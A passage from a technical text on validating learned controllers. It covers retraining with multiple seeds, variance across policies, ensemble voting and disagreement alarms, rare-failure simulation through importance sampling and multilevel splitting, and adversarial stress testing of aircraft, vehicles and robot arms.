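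The paper finds that this trade-off is common when the formula for predicting return is fixed. Training the predictor together with the policy eases the trade-off, and in the paper's simulated tasks it lowered the prediction error while keeping returns competitive. However, training needs a value for J, which before any live trial must come from a simulator or a fitted model of the deployment environment. If that model is wrong, the policy learns to be predictable in the model but can still behave unexpectedly on the plant.

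## Training the controller several times: what agreement and spread show

Training involves chance. The algorithm usually starts from random weights, draws its training examples in a random order and adds noise to its actions to try out new ones. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. With a different seed, the same data, simulator and reward produce a different policy. An evaluator who tests only one policy therefore cannot tell whether its results are typical of the training method. The evaluator can find out without a live trial by repeating the training with several seeds and comparing the resulting policies.

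The resulting policies form a policy ensemble. Its members control the plant, whereas the members of a model ensemble predict what the plant will do.

### The procedure

The evaluator trains K policies that differ only in their seed, keeping everything else the same, including the training algorithm, data, simulator, reward, network design and length of training. All K policies then go through the same offline tests, which should use the same starting states and disturbances so that no policy scores well just because it was given easier cases.

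The evaluator also needs to decide in advance which checkpoint of each training run counts, because performance can rise and fall during training, as it did for the toy-packing policy. The results have to include runs that ended badly. If five of 20 runs produce useless policies and the developer reports only the other 15, the training recipe looks more reliable than it is.

How much the random seed affects training depends on whether the policy starts from pretrained weights. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compares four kinds of robot-arm policy. For the two trained from scratch, the seed sets the initial weights. The other two start from weights that others pretrained on robot data, so the seed affects only the order of the examples and the noise. Retraining these two therefore doesn't show any variation that a new pretraining run would add.

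### Is the recipe reliable, and is this policy safe?

The spread between policies shows how reliable the training procedure is, which matters if engineers will retrain the controller every month or train a separate copy for each machine. If only one policy will ever run, its own behavior is what matters, and good results from 29 others cannot replace testing it.

The observed spread mixes real differences between policies with luck in the tests. Suppose policy i fails with probability pᵢ and the evaluator runs each policy n times. If the runs are independent, the expected variance splits into two parts:

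variance of observed failure rates = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n

The first part is the between-policy variance and the second is the within-policy variance. More runs per policy shrink only the within-policy variance. Training more policies gives a better estimate of the between-policy variance but does not reduce it, because it is a property of the training recipe.

### Twenty controllers for one reactor

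In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) trained 20 policies for a simulated chemical reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and the policy sets the coolant temperature to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 kelvin and the reactant concentration within limits. The team first computed the control invariant set, the states from which some sequence of coolant temperatures can keep the process within its limits indefinitely. Once the process leaves this set, it will eventually breach a limit, whatever coolant temperatures the policy chooses.

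The policies earned 10,000 points for each step that ended inside the set and lost 1,000 for each step that ended outside. Each policy trained for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. The researchers then tested each one for another 10,000 episodes in the same model of the reactor and counted an episode as a failure if the process left the set.

The average failure rate was 8.42%, but it varied widely between policies. One failed in 0.02% of episodes, five in 2% to 5%, another five in 5% to 9%, and nine in more than 10%, with the worst failing in 13.90%.

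The observed rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points across policies. With 10,000 test episodes per policy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.27 points, so more than 99% of the variance comes from differences between the policies.

Testing each policy for only ten episodes would have hidden these differences, because chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 8.7 points, almost twice the real spread. On average, about nine of the 20 policies would have completed all ten without a failure, although only one has a failure rate below 2%.

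The test episodes show that the runs had not arrived at similar policies, at least in the model. A developer could easily have concluded otherwise from the training curve, because the average score levelled off and the spread between runs narrowed. The study did not use a real reactor, so it measures how much the training recipe's results vary between runs but not how well any of the policies would control a plant.

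### What thirty passes out of thirty establish

The calculation behind the rule of three also works with policies in place of runs. Suppose an evaluator trains 30 policies and all of them pass. If q is the share of failing policies the recipe produces, solving (1 − q)³⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on q of about 9.5%. Showing with the same confidence that q is below 1% would take 299 policies without a failure.

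The bound covers only policies that fail the test, so it leaves out bad policies that pass a weak one. If passing requires 100 simulated runs without a failure, a policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing.

Runs of the same policy are no more independent than runs from the same starting position, so pooling 100 clean runs from each of thirty policies does not show that the average failure rate is below 0.1%. If 5% of the policies from a recipe always failed, the average failure rate would be 5%, yet there would still be a 21% chance that all thirty policies ran clean.

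A mistake that all 30 policies share is a more serious problem. The policies learned from the same data, in the same simulator and for the same reward. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator has a flaw that would make every policy fail on the plant. Suppose also that policies pass the simulated tests whether or not the flaw exists. The chance would still be 10% after 30 passes, or after 3,000.

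### Mistakes that every copy shares

Experiments with a robot arm show how large a shared error can be. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained policies entirely in simulation for tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. Training episodes began in many situations, from an arm still reaching for the object to an object almost in place. These policies needed the exact position of every object, which a real robot does not have. The team therefore used 80,000 of the policies' simulated runs to train further policies that work from camera images, and ran those on the real arm without further training.

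| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Peg into a hole | 55.45% | 85.37% |
| Leg screwed into a table | 43.69% | 56.36% |
| Drawer into a cabinet | 84.00% | 15.38% |

The drawer task had the best result in simulation and by far the worst in real runs. The real success percentages are consistent with totals of 41, 55 and 52 runs. If those totals are right, the drawer policy succeeded in 8 of 52 real runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 28%, so chance cannot account for the drop from 84% in simulation.

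In simulation, the arm had learned an unusual way to insert the drawer, flipping it over repeatedly and pushing it in without ever gripping it firmly. Yin and colleagues report that this flip is sensitive to small errors in how the simulated arm moves. They had calibrated friction and motor delay against the real arm, which reduced the typical error in the joint angles from about 7 degrees to less than 2, but this was accurate enough only for the peg and not for the drawer.

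Retraining the drawer policy with new seeds would not have exposed this error. Some copies might have learned a different technique, but any that learned the flip would have scored well in the simulator, because the simulator makes the flip look easier than it is.

To look for mistakes that the policies share, the evaluator has to change part of their common training setup. The evaluator can train some policies on different parts of the log, in a second simulator built by other people, or with a slightly different reward, and then test every policy in each simulator. If policies trained in one simulator do well there and badly in the other, at least one simulator is inaccurate in a way that matters. Agreement across both simulators is better evidence than agreement among 30 seeds in one, though both can still omit the same effect.

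### Four copies of a robot-arm policy

The robot-arm comparison is one of the few cases here where several copies of a policy ran on real hardware. Cowling taught an inexpensive arm to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The policies learned by imitating 12 to 200 human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Each policy had one attempt at each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls, with a 30-second limit per attempt.

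One of the four kinds was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model with pretrained weights. Four copies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds gave these results (the brackets show 95% intervals):

| Copy | Runs in which the arm started moving | Successful runs | Successes among runs that started |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 (6–51%) | 1 of 10 (2–40%) | 1 of 2 |
| B | 3 of 10 (11–60%) | 3 of 10 (11–60%) | 3 of 3 |
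| C | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | 4 of 10 (17–69%) | 4 of 6 |
| D | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 7 of 10 (40–89%) | 7 of 10 |

The copies differ mainly in how often the arm starts. If all four copies started equally often, differences this large would have a probability of about 0.001 under an exact test. The same test gives 0.057 for overall success and 0.75 for success after starting. The copies seem to handle the ball about equally well once the arm is moving, although two or three runs are too few to tell much about copies A and B.

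Splitting the variance leads to the same conclusion. The start rates have a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, and chance accounts for about an eighth of their variance. Chance accounts for about a third of the variance in overall success. These shares are rough because they come from only four policies.

Cowling tested some checkpoints twice to measure directly how much scores vary within a policy. Over twelve such pairs of tests, the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. The outcome changed in 40 of 120 pairs of matching runs, compared with the 44 expected if all runs were independent. A single result from one arrangement is therefore hardly repeatable, and two policies tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before the difference can be distinguished from chance.

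Retests can also reveal variation caused by changes in the light or the hardware, rather than by the policy or chance in a single run. A copy of Diffusion Policy, one of the policy types trained from scratch, scored 7 out of 10 and then 2 out of 10 six days later. If an evaluator tests copies on different days, changes in test conditions can look like differences between seeds. All the SmolVLA tests took place on one day, which reduces this problem, but the brightness still varied by more than a factor of two.

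The other two kinds of policy showed no clear differences between copies, but with only ten runs per copy, only very large differences would have been visible. For ACT, the other kind trained from scratch, the four copies trained on 100 demonstrations scored 7, 10, 10 and 10, which may or may not be due to chance.

### Held-out error could not tell the copies apart

The easiest score to get before running these policies on the arm was their error on demonstrations withheld from training. A companion paper, Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), compares this score with the results on the arm. Each policy is given the recorded images from 25 withheld demonstrations, and its error is how far its actions are from the demonstrator's. The four SmolVLA copies had errors within about 1% of each other, although on the arm one started in every run and another in only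 two of ten.

Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, rank correlations between held-out error and success ranged from −0.22 to +0.28, and none was distinguishable from zero. Across policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations, lower error went with more successes for every kind of policy, with correlations from −0.23 to −0.88. But policies that learned from more demonstrations had both lower error and more success, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced correlations about as strong.

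Comparing prediction errors across different kinds of policy was misleading. The kind with the lowest error on 200 demonstrations was a version of Diffusion Policy that succeeded in only 3 of 110 real runs across all amounts of data. This is partly because the errors cover between 24 and 100 future steps, depending on the policy, and steps further ahead are harder to predict. Only SmolVLA and π0.5, the two pretrained kinds, can be compared fairly, because both predict 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%.

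This is because the human demonstrator always moved the arm eventually, so the held-out demonstrations contain no example of an arm that stays at rest for 30 seconds. Each begins with an idle stretch, typically 2.8 seconds long, when the arm should hold still, and a policy that never moves gets these frames right. When Cowling cut the idle stretch out of the training data, Diffusion Policy failed to start in 15 of 150 runs, compared with 106 of 110 before. The held-out scores became slightly worse, but they are not strictly comparable because they came from different frames.

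A policy trained by reinforcement learning is less likely to have this fault, because an arm that never moves earns little reward in training. Held-out scores are still generally weak evidence of how a policy will perform under distribution shift.

Held-out error still helps show when further training has stopped helping, and an unusually high value can reveal a faulty training run. Cowling also finds that among SmolVLA runs in which the arm started, held-out error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success. However, the comparison again mixes policies trained on 12 demonstrations with policies trained on 200, which makes the correlation less impressive than it sounds.

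The developer also has to measure the error of the final action rather than the loss that training minimises. SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy learn by removing noise that the algorithm has added to demonstrations. During training, their denoising loss on held-out data rose two- to fivefold, while the error of their actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run after a tenth of the planned training.

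As a more direct offline test for the arm's failure to start, Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its actions would move the arm within a second. An evaluator could also run this check on photographs of the real workspace, taken in its normal light with the arm at rest and the policy disconnected from the motors. The light matters because Diffusion Policy trained with the idle stretch started in 16 of 50 runs in bright light but only 2 of 50 in dim light.

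### Choosing one policy

When developers train 20 policies and choose the one with the best score on a few test runs to install, that score is partly luck. If all 20 are equally good and each has a 50% chance of success on any run, there is a 68% chance that at least one will succeed in 8 or more of its ten runs. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy again on fresh runs and report only the new result.

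Another remedy is to rank the policies by a lower confidence bound instead of the observed success rate. This can place a policy that has done well in many runs above one that has been perfect in a few. For example, if one policy has succeeded in 10 of 10 runs and another in 480 of 500, the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals are 72% and 94%, so the second ranks higher.

For the reactor, choosing the best of the 20 policies works well by this standard. The chosen policy failed in 2 of 10,000 episodes, and even after allowing for the selection, its failure rate in the model is below about 0.1%. This result doesn't apply to the next policy trained the same way, which can be expected to fail in about 8% of episodes. A company that plans to retrain the controller every month would therefore have to train and test a new set of policies each time.

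A policy that fails too often does not always need to be retrained from scratch. Bo and colleagues took one with a failure rate of 7.91% and let it continue learning whenever the model predicted that its next action would take the process out of the set. It then failed in 0.02% of test episodes, matching the best of the original 20 policies.

Running more simulations does not correct errors in the simulator. Suppose the true returns of 20 policies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator's estimate of each return has an independent error with the same standard deviation. The top-ranked policy will score about 13 points above average in simulation but only about 6.6 points above average on the plant. The other half of its lead comes from simulator error, because a policy is more likely to rank first if the simulator overestimates its return. A lower confidence bound based only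 on the number of simulated runs does not account for this error.

### Voting during operation

Engineers can install several policies and combine their actions at every step, instead of choosing one policy. If there are only a few possible actions, such as opening or closing a valve, the controller can take the action that most of the policies choose. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, it can take the mean or the median.

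Voting helps most when the policies make different mistakes. Suppose five policies each choose wrongly in 10% of situations. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.9%. If half of each policy's mistakes occur in situations where all five are wrong, the majority is wrong in about 5.1%. Adding policies cannot bring this below 5%, the share of situations where they all make the same mistake.

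A majority vote can also do worse than the best copy. Three of the four SmolVLA copies often left the arm at rest, while copy D moved it in every run. If starting had required votes from at least three copies, and the copies had chosen independently, the arm would have moved in about 29% of runs.

Averaging the policies' actions can produce an action that none of them would output. If two policies steer left around an obstacle and two steer right, the average steers straight into it. When the action is a single number, the median of an odd number of policies is always an action that one of them output. But the median can switch from one policy's action to another's between steps, so that the controller completes neither manoeuvre.

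A vote is therefore a new controller. It may be unstable even if every member is stable on its own, so the evaluator has to put the combination through the same closed-loop tests as any single policy. Running several networks also takes more time or extra hardware. In Cowling's tests, the arm paused for about 0.17 seconds each time π0.5 computed its next group of movements. Four copies computing one after another would pause it for about 0.7 seconds.

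### Disagreement as a warning

A third use keeps one policy in charge and employs the others as an alarm. At each step all K policies receive the same measurements, and the monitor computes the spread of their proposed actions:

d(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ ‖πᵢ(x) − ū(x)‖²

Here πᵢ(x) is the action that policy i outputs in state x, and ū(x) is the average of the K actions. If d exceeds a threshold, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback controller or a human operator. As with a model ensemble, the policies should agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones.

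A SmolVLA copy that starts moving and one that holds still must be proposing different actions. Comparing the four copies' outputs on photographs of the workspace would therefore probably have revealed a problem that the held-out error missed, though it would not have shown which copy was right.

Alarms also occur when nothing is wrong. Two policies may steer around an obstacle on different sides, both safely, and the monitor will register a large disagreement. The threshold is therefore a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If it lets through 99% of normal steps and the controller acts ten times a second, a false alarm will occur every ten seconds on average. Requiring several large disagreements in a row reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

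A delayed alarm may come too late for the fallback to recover, as it would for the car already ten metres from the wall. The evaluator can check this in simulation by handing control to the fallback at each alarm and counting how many runs end safely.

The most dangerous case is a failure with no alarm beforehand. This can happen when the policies share a mistake, because they then agree with each other, as the 25 straight lines did when they all predicted a large benefit at full power. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator can count how many of the failed simulated runs had no alarm beforehand. This count covers only failures that the simulator can produce. If every copy had learned to flip the drawer, the policies could have agreed closely while the real arm failed.

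### Repeated training of language models

The same two questions about recipe and policy apply to language models, but training a large one from scratch several times is rarely affordable. Researchers can more easily repeat the last stage of training on a small model.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model reads a group conversation, writes out its reasoning, and then decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The researchers wanted to know whether changing the reward would make the decision depend more on that reasoning. One reward gave credit only for correct decisions. The other added a bonus when cutting the reasoning short changed a correct decision.

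To measure the dependence, they first replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text of the same length, and then kept the first half of the reasoning instead. If the reasoning matters, the filler should change more decisions than the cut does. In the original model the filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the cut 27.7%, a gap of 0.126. They then trained the model three times with each reward:

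| Reward | First run | Second run | Third run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With the bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

With the first reward, even the sign of the gap depended on the seed. A team that trained only once with each reward could have concluded that the bonus raised the gap by 0.18 (from the second run of each) or lowered it by about 0.05 (from the third). The averages differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054, so six runs are not enough to show that the bonus affects the gap.

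Testing each model on more conversations would not have solved this, because the gap was already statistically significant within every run, including the one where it was negative. Those tests show only that the gap is real for one particular trained model, which is the within-policy question. Choosing between two rewards means comparing training recipes, so Mendi and Bent conclude that the comparison should count training runs rather than conversations.

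The experiment also understates how much the results of complete retraining might vary. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and left the original 8 billion unchanged, so all six models share any errors the original had learned.

Each run took two to three hours. Halving the standard error would require about four times as many runs, or 24 in total, which would take 48 to 72 hours of computing. That is feasible for a small adapter. A developer who has trained a large model only once can sample thousands of its answers and measure how much they vary, but cannot estimate the variation between training runs.

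## Searching simulations for rare failures

Retraining a controller or simulating it a few thousand times is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million runs. The evaluator can simulate more runs, but almost all the computing time will go to runs without a failure.

If a share p of runs fails and the evaluator simulates M of them at random, the relative error of the estimated rate is

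√((1 − p)/(pM))

as *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) sets out. For a rate of one in a million, an error of 10% takes about 10⁸ runs, enough to see about 100 failures. At one second per run, a single processor would need more than three years.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any disturbances that make the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A single failure gives engineers something to investigate, but they can't tell from it how often failures happen. For many systems, they already expect that some failure is possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves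 into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid.

Judging the likelihood of a failure requires a disturbance model p(x|s), which gives the probability of each disturbance x in state s. Disturbances here include gusts, sensor errors and other drivers' manoeuvres. Most search methods also need a measure of how close a run came to failing, such as the largest angle a pole reached.

### Drawing dangerous disturbances on purpose

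Importance sampling also works here, with disturbances in place of logged actions. The evaluator draws them from a distribution q that makes failures common, then reweights the failures. With N runs, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w, summed over the runs that fail

where w is the product over the run's steps of p(x|s)/q(x|s). With logged data, the old controller has already fixed the sampling distribution, but here the evaluator can choose it.

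Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and gusts follow a normal distribution. The crash rate is then about 1.02 in a million. If the evaluator raises the mean gust to that limit, half of the simulated runs crash. To correct for the shift, the evaluator counts a crash just past the limit as 0.0000126 of a crash, and crashes from stronger gusts as even less. Estimating the crash rate with an error of 10% then takes about 540 runs, compared with 98 million using the original gust distribution.

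The evaluator rarely knows in advance where the failures are. The best possible q is the distribution of the failing runs themselves, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, explain, so finding it seems to require the failures that the search is looking for. The cross-entropy method gets there in stages:

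1. Simulate 1,000 runs with disturbances from q, which starts out equal to p.
2. Pick the tenth of the runs that came closest to failure.
3. Refit q to the disturbances in those runs, counting each run by its weight w.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the runs fail. Then refit q to the failing runs and estimate the rate from a fresh batch.

For the drone, the average gust under q would move from 0 to about 1.76, 3.32, 4.80 and 4.94, so the procedure would take five batches, or 5,000 runs.

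The estimate can be badly wrong if q misses some of the failures. Suppose an equally strong gust from the other side would also bring the drone down, but q concentrates on gusts from one side. The true rate is then 2.03 in a million. Under q, strong enough gusts from the other side come up less than once in 10²⁰ runs, so the estimate stays near 1.02 in a million, half the true value, and its computed error stays small. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this under-coverage. If one of the neglected failures does turn up, its enormous weight can dominate the estimate and make it too high. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when the failures lie in several separate regions.

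Delecki and his co-authors let the sampling distribution q depend on the state. A neural network receives the current state and outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance. In their pendulum example, the network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning, which produced falls on both sides. All 200 random runs shown for comparison were safe. Delecki and his co-authors report more accurate estimates on four systems than plain simulation and earlier importance sampling gave.

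*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual error formulas hold only for large samples. The bound still applies only to the simulator and its disturbance model.

### Splitting the path to failure into levels

Multilevel splitting, which dates from the 1950s, saves the runs that have come partway to failure and continues from there, without changing the disturbance model.

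Suppose a balancing controller fails when its pole leans more than 30 degrees. The evaluator sets levels at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 degrees and simulates 1,000 runs. Perhaps 100 of them pass 5 degrees before they end. The evaluator saves the complete state of each at the moment it crosses, starts ten copies from it with fresh disturbances, and counts how many of these 1,000 copies pass 10 degrees. After six levels, the failure rate is the product of the shares that passed:

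p̂ = p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂₆

If each level has a pass probability of 0.1, the failure rate is one in a million. In the ideal case, where the levels are independent, the squared relative errors of the six shares add up:

6 × (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054

The relative error is the square root of this, about 23%. The method uses 6,000 runs, many of them short because they start partway through. Random simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

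The levels have to be well placed. For a given number of levels, the error is smallest when all have the same pass probability, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). If no run passes a level, the procedure stops and returns an estimate of zero, as *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) describes. With 1,000 runs, this practically never happens at a pass probability of 0.1, but it happens 37% of the time at 0.001. Adaptive versions avoid guessing where to place the levels by setting each new one so that a fixed share of the current runs passes it. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) calls this approach adaptive multilevel splitting or subset simulation.

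In practice, the estimate is less reliable than in the ideal case because copies of the same run resemble each other. If 90 of the 100 runs that pass the first level barely pass it and soon recover, the later levels consist mostly of descendants of the other ten. Repeating the whole procedure with new random seeds shows how much the estimate actually varies.

The levels can also be a poor guide to failure. If the pole falls mainly when a sensor fails, and sensors fail just as often when the pole is upright, copying the runs that lean the most does little to find these falls. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with adaptive importance sampling for systems that can fail in several ways.

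### Training an adversary

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure. A second learner chooses the disturbances, and its aim is to make the controller fail in the most probable way. In the version by Lee and colleagues, it receives

- log p(x|s) at each step, so that unlikely disturbances cost more
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not.

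Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If a car hits a pedestrian after one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the learner loses 6.9 points. If the same crash needs two independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, it loses 9.2, so training favors the first. The miss distance guides the learner before it has found any failure.

The learner does not need access to the simulator's internals. It can choose the random seeds from which the simulator draws its disturbances, and replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly. Lee and colleagues used this method to test a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Controlling the seeds mattered because the prototype came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision,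 in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations. Given equal computing time, random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting situations. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and orders to climb or descend at the same rate, so they never separated vertically. The developers already knew of this problem, which suggests the search was finding real weaknesses.

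The search found failures in 18 of the 100 starting situations, but 18% is not the system's failure rate. In almost six million random encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000. The other 82 starting situations are not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a failure. The study also gives a probability density for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This describes one exact sequence of disturbances, so it is useful for comparing similar failures but is not the probability that such a failure will happen.

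In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used for the aircraft, and it did so more efficiently. Delecki and his co-authors point out that either kind of search tends to settle on one failure. An evaluator who wants several therefore has to restart the search elsewhere or reward it for finding something new.

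When each simulated run takes a lot of computation, the evaluator can also fit a faster model that predicts which conditions lead to failure and use it to choose the next run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model both to search for failures and to estimate their probability.

### Testing a car in hostile traffic

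The best-known large study of this kind, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), trained simulated drivers to provoke crashes with an automated car. The simulated drivers normally behaved as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the most dangerous one made a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network had learned. The study still estimated a crash rate, using importance weights to correct for the added hostile moves.

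Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of the task, in which the drivers only had to cause crashes, because most training steps contained nothing dangerous. Training worked after Feng and colleagues removed those steps, which made up 99.3% of the total, and joined the remaining ones together.

The team counted how many tests it took to bring the 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimated crash rate:

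| Test | Recorded-style traffic | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

On the simulated highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once in 310 tests in hostile traffic. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 hostile tests would have been enough. The weights varied, so the team needed about ten times as many.

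These counts exclude the simulations used to train the traffic. But the team reused the trained traffic, without training it further, to test a second driving program, and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than with ordinary traffic.

In the track tests, a real car drove on a real road among virtual vehicles, so the tests covered the car's own mechanics and control but still relied on the simulator for other traffic. The 25 million and 21 million tests are calculated requirements and were not run, so no long series of ordinary track runs confirms the two estimates. The confidence interval from the 156 tests also doesn't account for types of crash that never occurred in them.

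The simulated highway gives stronger evidence, because the team also ran about 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. The weighted crash rates agreed with those results, both overall and by type of crash. Training the traffic only on its own latest behaviour led to underestimates of the crash rate, which the team avoided by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses the problem of rare training signals differently, by computing a field of risk around the vehicle that guides the learner even when no crash occurs.

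### Starting tests close to danger

The evaluator can also start a reinforcement-learning controller's runs in situations where a mistake would be serious. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find such situations with a depth-first search. The search tries actions in sequence, backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it completes the task. The states it backtracked to that lie on the successful route are boundary states, where the controller can still avoid failure but a wrong action may make failure unavoidable.

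When outcomes are random, simulating an action once can miss a dangerous response, so the search has to repeat each action. If the rarest response has a probability of 0.1, 22 repetitions give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

To test a policy, the evaluator replays the successful route to a boundary state, or to a point shortly before or after it, then hands control to the policy. The test fails if the policy reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. In further tests, the evaluator tries every combination of actions just before the boundary. Tappler and colleagues applied the method to policies that play Super Mario Bros. The share of failed tests measures how well a policy escapes danger, but not how often it would get into danger.

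Handing over too late is useless, because even a perfect controller would then fail.

### Letting many policies choose the tests

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of trained policies to remove such impossible tests and find difficult ones. Each policy attempts each candidate test. A test's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, so a test that 14 of 15 policies fail scores 0.93. A test that every policy fails scores zero because it may be impossible.

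To keep the tests varied, the method sorts them into a grid. One axis measures how differently the policies behave in a test, and the other measures how confident they are at the start of the test. The method keeps only the hardest test in each cell in the suite.

The team trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games. It used 15 to select tests, then checked whether those tests were hard for another 20 policies of similar strength. A policy failed a test if its game ended within the first ten steps.

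When the candidates came from a program that searches for failures of a single policy, the selected tests made the 20 policies fail more often than that policy's solvable failures did, by about 5 percentage points in Asterix, 17 in Breakout, 10 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders. The share of the single policy's failures that were confirmed as solvable ranged from 38% in Space Invaders to 89% in Seaquest.

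Using more policies to select tests made the tests harder, but each added policy helped less than the one before, while the computation required rose in proportion to the number of policies. The grid also affected the results. When the team kept only the 2,500 highest-scoring tests in Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of all passes, so the suite mostly measured how the other policies differed from that one.

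Discarding every test that all 15 policies fail can hide a flaw they share. Policies from one training recipe can have the same flaw, and the tests that expose it then look impossible. An evaluator should instead set these tests aside and try them with a different kind of controller, such as a planner or a human operator. If any of these controllers can pass a test, it exposes a flaw that the policies share.

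### Failures that mislead

An adversary can exploit errors in the simulator, just as a policy can during training. Several of the aircraft failures required a pilot to manoeuvre sharply against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do. Others began with a sudden dive towards nearby traffic. Real pilots would have received an earlier traffic alert, but the simulator did not model the effect of that alert. In another case, it was unclear whether aircraft could reach the starting positions.

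A search can also miss real failures that the simulator leaves out, and this error is harder to notice. The simulated aircraft sensors had no noise. The vehicle study varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not other conditions, such as the weather. Comparing the simulator with real runs may reveal some of these gaps. Mathematical proof, where possible, can rule out failures only within its stated model.

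An estimated rate also depends on the tail of the disturbance model, where data is usually scarce. In the drone example, a log of 10,000 gusts would almost certainly contain none above 4.75 standard deviations, so the estimate assumes that the normal curve holds far beyond the data. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the real crash rate is almost eight times the estimate.

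The evaluator can check this using the same runs, because the disturbance model p enters the importance-sampling estimate through the weights. Recomputing the weights with another plausible model in place of p gives a new rate, provided that q also covers the failures that matter under that model. Reporting the range of these rates is more honest than reporting one rate with a narrow interval.

### From a list of failures to regression tests

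A search can return hundreds of failures, many of them versions of the same one. The evaluator first replays each failure to confirm it, then checks whether the starting state is reachable, whether the disturbances are physically possible, and whether any controller could have avoided the failure. If a simulator error caused the failure, the developers should correct it and repeat the search, because the first search may have found mostly failures that depend on that error.

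The evaluator next groups the remaining failures by cause. Lee and colleagues did this by hand and found that most near-collisions had several causes, such as a turn that shortened the time available and a change of height during the pilot's delay. With importance sampling, the evaluator can calculate each group's failure rate by adding up the weights in the group and dividing by the total number of runs, then rank the groups by rate and severity.

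Some failures may not be worth removing. ACAS X could guard against sudden dives by warning pilots earlier, but this would also produce more unnecessary alerts. The developers have to weigh the added protection against the extra alerts and record any failure they accept.

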